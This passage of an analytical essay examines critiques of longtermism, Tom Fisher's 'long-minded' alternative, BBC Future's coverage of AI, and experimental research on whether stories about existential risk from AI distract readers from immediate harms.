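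These replies defend longtermists better than they defend the calculations. If only the total matters and the future is big enough, sacrificing people today will sometimes give the higher total, even if longtermists are kind people who wouldn't do it. To rule out such sacrifices, a longtermist needs a separate moral rule, such as a ban on seriously harming some people to benefit others. Plenty of moral theories include one, and longtermists can adopt it and still care about the future.

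### Leaving institutions alone

Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, published her criticism in spring 2023, a few months after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's charitable fund had given millions to effective altruist organisations. Crary thought that journalists who focused on the scandal had missed a deeper fault. She argued that longtermists do not examine the political and economic system that helped cause the dangers they worry about, and that this makes their philosophy attractive to rich donors. On climate change, for example, she found that MacAskill and his fellow longtermist Toby Ord discuss clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but not a substantial change in how society works.

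Crary reports the effective altruists' reply that nothing in their principles stops them from supporting social movements or using the methods of sociology and political theory. MacAskill also writes in his book that solving climate change needs companies like Shell "to go out of business". Crary calls this empty rhetoric because MacAskill's practical advice is to donate to effective charities.

Crary's criticism is stronger when applied to what longtermists have funded than to what they could fund, since a donation can help change institutions by paying for a campaign to change the law. She goes further and says that an impartial, calculating approach cannot recognise structural injustice at all. But in the hinge paper MacAskill counts the spread of rights for women and minorities as moral progress, and gives moral progress as a main reason why people today can do more good than their ancestors.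 He can evidently recognise such injustice once a movement has defeated it. It is much harder to show that he could have used his method to identify the movement beforehand, as Crary's challenge requires.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, offers a compromise. He doubts that we live at the hinge of history. In a passage that Crary quotes, he says that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as anything else to improve the future if we do, and worth doing even if we don't. Crary rejects this too, because it leaves effective altruism's methods in place. It also offers less protection than Singer suggests, since education does little to stop an engineered pathogen.

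### Fisher's own view

By 2023 Fisher had stopped calling himself a long-termist. His newsletter was originally called *The Long-termist's Field Guide*, and according to the Long Now Foundation's *The Vocabulary of Long Term Thinking*, the newsletter's glossary listed the Oxford kind of longtermism as one of several meanings of "long". By the time *The Long View* came out, he preferred "long-minded". In Resilience's *A lexicon of time* (2023), the futures researcher Andrew Curry explains that effective altruists had taken over the older term.

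Fisher agrees with longtermists that future generations deserve much more attention and that short-termism is dangerous. In an article about the book for a British charity, the Intergenerational Foundation, he listed the news stories he kept seeing about 2100, including one putting the chance of human extinction by then at one in six. That story seems to misstate Ord's estimate, which covers every kind of existential catastrophe, including those that people survive.

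Fisher differs from longtermists over where concern for the future should come from. He wrote that longtermists rely on abstract calculations about the number of people not yet born. He would begin with the relationships people already have with their relatives and predecessors. His examples include Zoroastrians who keep a flame burning, followers of Shinto who have been rebuilding the same shrine for over 1,300 years, and a poem in the streets of Utrecht that grows by one letter every Saturday. According to a review in the NZ Herald, he acknowledges the controversies about longtermism but concentrates on "cathedral thinking" and being a good ancestor.

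Fisher also disputes that the future has to compete with the present. In an essay for Vox, which Resilience quotes, he called longtermism's framing "apparently zero-sum" and said a long view can be "plural and democratic". In *'We human beings are just flashes of sunlight on a pond'* (Ivan, 2023), he said that some moments require attending only to the present. While he was writing the book, his son was stillborn. In the operating theatre, he and his wife talked about happy memories and hoped for a better time, and he found that thinking about the past and the future helped them through it.

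This approach avoids the worst of Torres's objections, because nobody who begins with their own family will propose trading a million living people for a tiny change in the odds. Affection for descendants is also easier to feel, but it fades over the generations and gives little reason to care about people a million years from now. The approach also doesn't settle what to do when there isn't enough money to help both present and future people. Longtermists at least have a method for comparing the two, even if the numbers are shaky.

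Fisher also applied his view to journalism. He told Ivan that he had once looked back at a BBC News page from ten years earlier and wondered how many of its stories had mattered. He said the long fall in global poverty gets little coverage because it happens slowly, and that he was looking for ways to commission reporting on trends like that.

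## Coverage of AI and the evidence of influence

AI comes up often in the papers behind BBC Future's essays on the far future, especially superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The influence of BBC Future's features about AI itself is much harder to trace. Research institutes told their followers about its essays on collapse and catastrophe, but only one AI feature, a glossary, seems to have attracted much notice outside the BBC.

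### The summits of 2014 and 2016

BBC Future had already covered AI at its first World-Changing Ideas Summit, held in New York on 21 October 2014, a few months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, his book on the dangers of advanced AI. BBC Studios' press release, *BBC Future Assembles Top Minds for the World-Changing Ideas Summit* (2014), lists sessions on drones, living on other planets and robots ("Can't Live with Them, Can't Kill Them"). The speakers included Kate Darling of the MIT Media Lab and Mary Cummings, who ran a programme on humans and autonomy at Duke University. None of the announced speakers came from an existential-risk institute.

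The second summit was in Sydney on 15 November 2016, according to Mediaweek's *BBC's World-Changing Ideas summit coming to Australia* (2016). Fisher, by then the editor of BBC Future, curated it. B&T's *Astronauts Coming To BBC's World-Changing Ideas Summit* describes a programme that put AI under the heading "Understanding Humanity", along with psychology, health and longevity. The behavioural scientist Kevin Corti was to talk about how AI will change us. Another speaker was to present a device that records brain signals from inside a blood vessel and might let paralysed people control a wheelchair. None of the announced talks was about extinction. As at the 2012 launch, the focus was on how technology would soon change people's lives.

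IBM, which was selling AI to businesses at the time, and National Australia Bank sponsored the Sydney summit. BBC Future planned to publish stories, videos and graphics to accompany the event, according to B&T's *BBC Set To Bring Its ‘World-Changing’ Summit To Sydney*. There is no evidence that IBM influenced what BBC Future published.

Other parts of the BBC were covering the dangers of AI in the same years. Calum Chace, who wrote *Surviving AI*, gave 15 interviews to BBC radio and television stations around the corporation's Machine Intelligence Week in September 2015. In 2017 he recorded an essay for the World Service about a public row between Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk over superintelligence. His long list of media appearances includes BBC News and the BBC's history magazine, but not BBC Future. The Future of Humanity Institute's *BBC News covers the FHI* announces another such story,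 which reported that more academic papers had been published on snowboarding in the previous year than on human extinction.

The BBC also had a website on technology and geopolitics called Future Now. Its founding editor, Will Douglas Heaven, is now senior editor for AI at *MIT Technology Review*. It is unclear whether the site was part of BBC Future.

### The A-Z of AI

The glossary is Fisher's "The A-Z of AI: 30 terms you need to understand artificial intelligence". Fisher gives no date for it on his website, but it is third in a list of articles that seems to run from newest to oldest, ending with the 2019 essays. It most likely appeared in 2023, when many readers were trying ChatGPT for the first time and other publications were also explaining the vocabulary. That August, Lifehacker's *Your Ultimate AI Glossary* (2023) defined 20 terms for people who kept hearing about chatbots and deep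 learning. TIME also compiled an A to Z, hoping it would help the public join the debate about AI as they had with climate change.

That debate was heated in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and chief executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The same year, *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes the two sides as rival narratives, one about AI escaping human control and the other about harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. A glossary is a cautious way to cover such a debate, because defining a term commits the writer to much less than an essay does, but the choice of terms can still favour one side. TIME's glossary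 includes "Competitive Pressure", which is more useful to someone worried about a race between AI companies than to someone who wants help with a chatbot.

Fisher's website lists 16 of his BBC articles, and the glossary is the only one about AI. The others are on subjects such as volcanoes, the next supercontinent and the clocks that define the time. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out his feature on the hinge of history, and BBC Future had many other writers, so the site has very probably published more about AI than outsiders have recorded. But there is no good evidence that it has published a large body of work on superintelligence or the future of work.

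The record is no better for 2025 and 2026, although AI was constantly in the news. Independent reports from those years cover BBC.com's business, including its new subscriptions, but contain little about BBC Future's articles on AI. It is also unclear who has commissioned BBC Future's essays on the long term since Fisher moved to *Aeon*.

### Recommendations, citations and notices

The British civil service recommends the glossary. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) glossary and prompt library*, a page for analysts in government, explains 17 terms in plain English and links to 11 other glossaries, including the BBC's. Another is titled "Key AI terms for 2026 and beyond", so somebody has updated the list recently and kept Fisher's glossary. The links are in alphabetical order, so the BBC's high position is not a sign of quality. The list includes glossaries from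 Oxford University and the UK Parliament, but also one from Zendesk, which sells customer-service software.

This influence is modest. Officials evidently found the glossary clear enough to be useful at work, but none of the 17 terms on their own page concerns extinction or superintelligence. Most of the rest of the page is prompts for drafting award nominations.

Effective altruists, by contrast, cite BBC Future for its ideas about the far future. The *Hinge of history* entry in the EA Forum's wiki lists Fisher's 2020 feature first among five suggestions for further reading. The footnotes supporting its claims cite other people, chiefly Parfit and MacAskill, so the wiki's editors treated the feature as a helpful introduction rather than an authority.

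The dates also suggest that the influence ran from effective altruists to BBC Future. On 3 September 2019, MacAskill posted an early version of his argument about the hinge of history on the forum, where it has drawn 147 comments, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote about the question for Vox later that month. Fisher's feature appeared a year later, on 23 September 2020, and brought the debate to a wider readership.

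A psychology page at the University of Queensland also links to Fisher's essay on short-termism, along with several gibbon and orangutan charities. The 1.5 million views that CSER reported for its researchers' articles are the best sign of a large general audience. But that figure includes people who opened an article and stopped after a paragraph, and CSER was reporting it to its own management board as a success.

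People who compile reading lists are usually already interested in the subject, as are many of those who use them. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay about extinction and 600 of them then say extinction is a serious danger. The essay changed very few minds if 590 already thought so, but hundreds if only 200 did. The links and view count would be the same in both cases. To find out which had happened, researchers would have to compare readers with similar people who had not read the essay.

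### What stories about extinction do to readers

There are general reasons to expect that the features had some effect. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) says that media coverage can influence public opinion, especially about new technologies that people have little experience of. AI fit that description better in 2019 than it does now, when many readers use it themselves.

Critics of existential-risk stories fear that they distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about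 its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and importance.

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating, in points on the scale. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant after correction for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would usually look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

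| What people rated | Scale | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (first) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (first) | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36* (second) | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42* (second) | +0.11* |

The headlines made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 is 7% of the distance from the bottom to the top of a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms, which every group in the third experiment considered more likely than existential ones.

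The fall of 0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction theory. It narrowly missed statistical significance (adjusted p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. However, only the second experiment included British participants. The third recruited only Americans, so it could not show whether British readers react differently.

The experiments also provide little evidence about BBC Future. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results, and their paper does not mention any BBC material. Reading five headlines is also very different from spending 20 minutes on a philosopher's essay, and answers given straight afterwards cannot show whether an effect lasts.

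In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected to Hoes's description of the existential risks as "sci-fi doom" but went further than Hoes in rejecting the distraction claim, which it said "simply is not true". That dismissal is too strong, because the critics are often talking about institutions. A minister has limited staff and a funder has limited money, so either could neglect biased software even if every voter still cared about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested for this reason, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can leave documented harms out of sight.

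The institutional version of the theory also needs evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through its causal steps and finds several doubtful. One is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction.

Other researchers have asked whether extinction is a good subject for persuading the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans that October. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. People aged 18 to 24 were a little more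 receptive to existential risk, ranking it fourth of the six themes.

Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation, so they looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Their method ranks messages against one another but cannot show whether any of them changed an opinion. Even the lowest-ranked message may persuade some people.

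Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of the result is more relevant to BBC Future. They argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and have trouble engaging with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about nuclear war, did affect public opinion, which they explain by noting that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that millions of them remembered the Second World War. If they are right, Fisher chose well when he opened the Deep Civilisation series with his daughter, but nobody has tested whether that opening worked better than a calculation about trillions of future people.

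Researchers could test whether a BBC Future essay influences ordinary readers by adapting the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), in which AI experts each read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were well-known warnings about technology, and the fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article on AI that did not mention existential risk. Researchers could then question the readers again some months later.
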